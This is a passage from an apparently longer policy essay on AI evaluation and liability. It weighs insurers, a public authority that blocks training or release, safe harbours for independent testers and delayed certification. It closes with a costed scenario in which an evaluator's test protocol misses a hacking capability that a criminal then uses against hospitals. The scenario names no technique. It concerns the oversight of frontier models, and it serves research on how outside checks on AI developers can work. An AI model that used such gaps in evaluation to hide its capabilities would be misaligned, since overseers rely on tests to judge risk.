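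Insurers have funded safety testing in other industries. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical products might start fires in the buildings they covered. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. *Choosing Gatekeepers* (Cunningham, 2004) similarly proposed letting companies, with their investors' approval, insure their accounts instead of relying on auditors whom investors might sue.

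The history of bond ratings supports moving the choice of evaluator away from the developer, since S&P's ratings rose when it began charging the companies it rated. But Weil's examples of insurers mostly involve hazards that cause frequent, moderate losses. An insurer that misjudges the risk of fires or car crashes finds out within a few years and can correct its prices. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for harm from everyday uses of AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

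Weil answers that insurers have often covered new technologies that had no record of losses, including satellites and nuclear reactors. They charge more when there is little evidence. A developer whose systems were hard to examine would pay a higher premium, so it would have a financial reason to give AI evaluators access, which could be more valuable to them than any fee.

Catastrophes are a harder problem. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Under the federal scheme for terrorism insurance, payouts cannot exceed $100 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of that. An insurer that cannot pay for the worst outcome has little reason to look for it. In Shavell's terms it is judgment-proof, like a small evaluator. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such risks, and suggests three additions. Insurers would have to publish their assessments and pay if these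 were false, all frontier developers would share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused, and courts would award extra damages after near misses. Weil points out that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as secure test environments, reduce the chance of a catastrophe too.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) raises a different objection to any scheme that relies on suing developers. Liability gives a company a reason not to investigate dangers, because victims can use what it finds as evidence against it. A company that has already caused more damage than it can pay for may also take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to cover it. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay additional damages if they cause harm without having hired competent, independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, their directors could be personally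 liable. This would create demand for evaluators without making the evaluators pay damages, but courts would have to recognise when a developer had hired a friendly one.

### A public authority that decides on release

Ramakrishnan doubts that lawsuits can ever be the main control on frontier AI, and argues that independent parties, whether officials or private firms, should have the legal power to check developers' work before risks "ripen into harm".

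*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside developers, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That should be long enough for all three tiers of testing that Britain's AI Security Institute was piloting in 2024. The power to block training matters because an authority that approved only releases would not have examined the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

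An authority with these powers could act on a bad test result. Gujarat's regulator could do this, but Apollo Research could not. A developer also couldn't choose a more lenient authority, at least within one country.

But a public authority can be powerful without being answerable for its mistakes. The FDA is largely immune from lawsuits and paid nothing over Vioxx. Its senior officials sometimes overrule sceptical reviewers when patients are desperate, as they did in approving Aduhelm and Elevidys. In AI, the pressure to approve would come from rich companies and from politicians worried about China.

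A legislature could require particular tests by law, which would make the approving authority easier to sue if it skipped them. It could also give accident investigations to a separate body, much as David Graham's criticism of the FDA implied. It could let the authority demand more evidence for models that might help build weapons than for routine updates, as Isakov and colleagues recommended varying the evidence required by disease. These changes would not make the tests more reliable. Officials who shared the British institute's doubts about current safety techniques would still have to either refuse much more capable models or approve them without good evidence.

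### Protecting evaluators and delaying certification

Some evaluators worry more about retaliation from developers than about lawsuits from victims. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe a model can lose their access to it or face legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues support one that would protect good-faith testing from lawsuits and account suspensions, provided that researchers disclose their findings responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this without waiting for a law, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

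Evaluators working under contract also fear that a developer will sue them if an honest report drives away customers. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that legal protection for independent evaluators is among the most useful things legislation could provide.

A safe harbour would have done little to ease the Hugging Face investigators' worry about losing future access, because OpenAI could still have refused it without suing anyone.

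Protecting evaluators from victims' claims is much riskier. If following best practice made an evaluator immune, the procedural-compliance defence would become law. The forecasting tournament suggests that evaluators might then write more persuasive but less accurate reports. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. They also worry that evaluators will turn down the most dangerous models if they face damages far out of proportion to their fees. A law could ease both concerns by protecting evaluators from developers' claims and capping their liability to injured people rather than removing it.

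BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants governments to hold off on designating AI auditors. In its letter opposing SB 813, it argued that a state designation makes a firm more credible to customers and courts, yet the bill required no minimum experience and no independent check of the firm's methods. It also argued that choosing auditors this early might favour some methods before anyone knew which were best. BSA's members would benefit from delay, but people who want more auditing describe the field in similar terms, including Brown, who told Fathom that it was "still the Wild West".

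BSA instead proposes that companies run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems. The 737 MAX is strong evidence against relying on that alone, because Boeing's employees identified the main dangers but the company kept the design. BSA also asked California to stop courts from treating the lack of an audit as evidence of fault, which would have removed one of the few legal reasons for companies to get audited.

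Evaluation methods may not mature if governments wait to require evaluations. Accountants developed their standards over decades of doing audits, often in response to scandals. A government could require evaluations now and publish the results, while forbidding anyone to present them as proof that a model is safe. Evaluators would then gain experience without issuing certificates that the science can't support.

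### One missed capability under each proposal

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier examples, which has $20 million in assets, charges a developer $600,000 to run its forty hacking tests on a model. This time it follows the protocol exactly and sees nothing suspicious. But the protocol left out a tool that lets the model break into hospital networks. A criminal connects the model to that tool and breaks in, and several patients die. Assume a court would make the developer pay $400 million unless one of the proposals protects it. Under today's law the evaluator would probably pay nothing, because it did what a competent evaluator would have done.

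| Proposal | Who pays | Who investigates | What the evaluator would probably have done differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators pay | The developer, with the evaluator taking over $6 million (Coffee) or $20 million (Partnoy, at 5 per cent) | Lawyers on each side | Charged more, added some cheap tests or refused the job |
| Licensed verifiers with a safe harbour | The criminal, so in practice the victims bear the loss | The licensing authority | Little, as long as the authority accepted the protocol |
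| Supervised profession | The developer | The overseer, which reads the file and can have another team repeat the tests | Stated what the tests could miss, and perhaps added the tool |
| Developers' insurers | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy | The insurer | Run any further tests the insurer would pay for |
| Public authority | The developer, since the authority is probably immune | The authority, or a separate body if the law creates one | Asked for more time, which the authority could grant by delaying release |
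| Protection and delay | The developer | The developer and any researchers who want to try | Reported its doubts more freely and issued no certificate |

The sums explain much of the last column. Suppose everyone puts the chance of this disaster at 1 per cent, and adding the missing tool to the tests would prevent it. Preventing it is then worth $4 million on average. An evaluator that expects to pay nothing has no financial reason to add the tool. Under Coffee's cap, an evaluator would spend up to $60,000 on it, and under Partnoy's percentage, up to $200,000. An insurer covering the full $400 million would spend up to $4 million.

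The developer would too, if it expected to pay the damages itself. A frontier developer could probably afford $400 million, so compulsory insurance changes less in this case than it first seems to. It would matter more if the damage were $50 billion and the insurers had the capital to cover it. If the damage were $5 trillion, neither the developer nor its insurer could pay more than a fraction of it, and only an authority that could stop the model in advance would have much effect.

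These figures assume that somebody had thought of the tool. If nobody had, making the evaluator or insurer pay more would not have produced the right test. More people trying different methods might have found it, which is the best argument for protecting outside researchers. An AAL-1 report would also have included a warning that it could miss abilities that take skill to draw out, but the hospitals would have gained little from it because they never chose to use the model.

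The proposals also differ in how much anyone would learn from the disaster. Under strict liability, the victims wouldn't have to show why the evaluator missed the danger, so its lawyers could settle without finding out. A licensing authority might be reluctant to blame a protocol it had approved. An insurer would want to know the cause, but might keep the answer from its competitors. The PCAOB-style overseer would have the right to read the evaluator's file, but the crucial evidence could be in the developer's logs. To explain the failure, investigators would need a legal right to see those logs, a right the Hugging Face investigators didn't have.
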